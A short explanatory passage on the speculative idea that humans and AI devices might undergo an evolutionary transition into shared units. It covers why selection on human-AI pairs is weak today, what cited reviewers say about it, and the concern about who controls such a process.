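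AI doesn't currently pass from parent to child. One model serves very many people, so a model that harmed one family would lose almost nothing. Developers also replace models far faster than people have children, so selection on families has little time to act. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's piece on a later paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, calls the idea "still speculative". *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's article, also describes this line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the issue. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a pair that evolved as a unit would need further organisation before it could count as a single mind.

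A shared fate also protects the pair more than it protects either member. Cells in an animal's body cooperate closely, but they have given up most of their independence, and the body can sacrifice them. Rainey is concerned that people could manipulate such a transition for malicious ends. Whoever required everyone to carry the devices, and decided which pairs did well, would have more power than either partner. In the experiment with red and green bacteria, the researchers had that power and decided every 48 hours which mixtures to discard.
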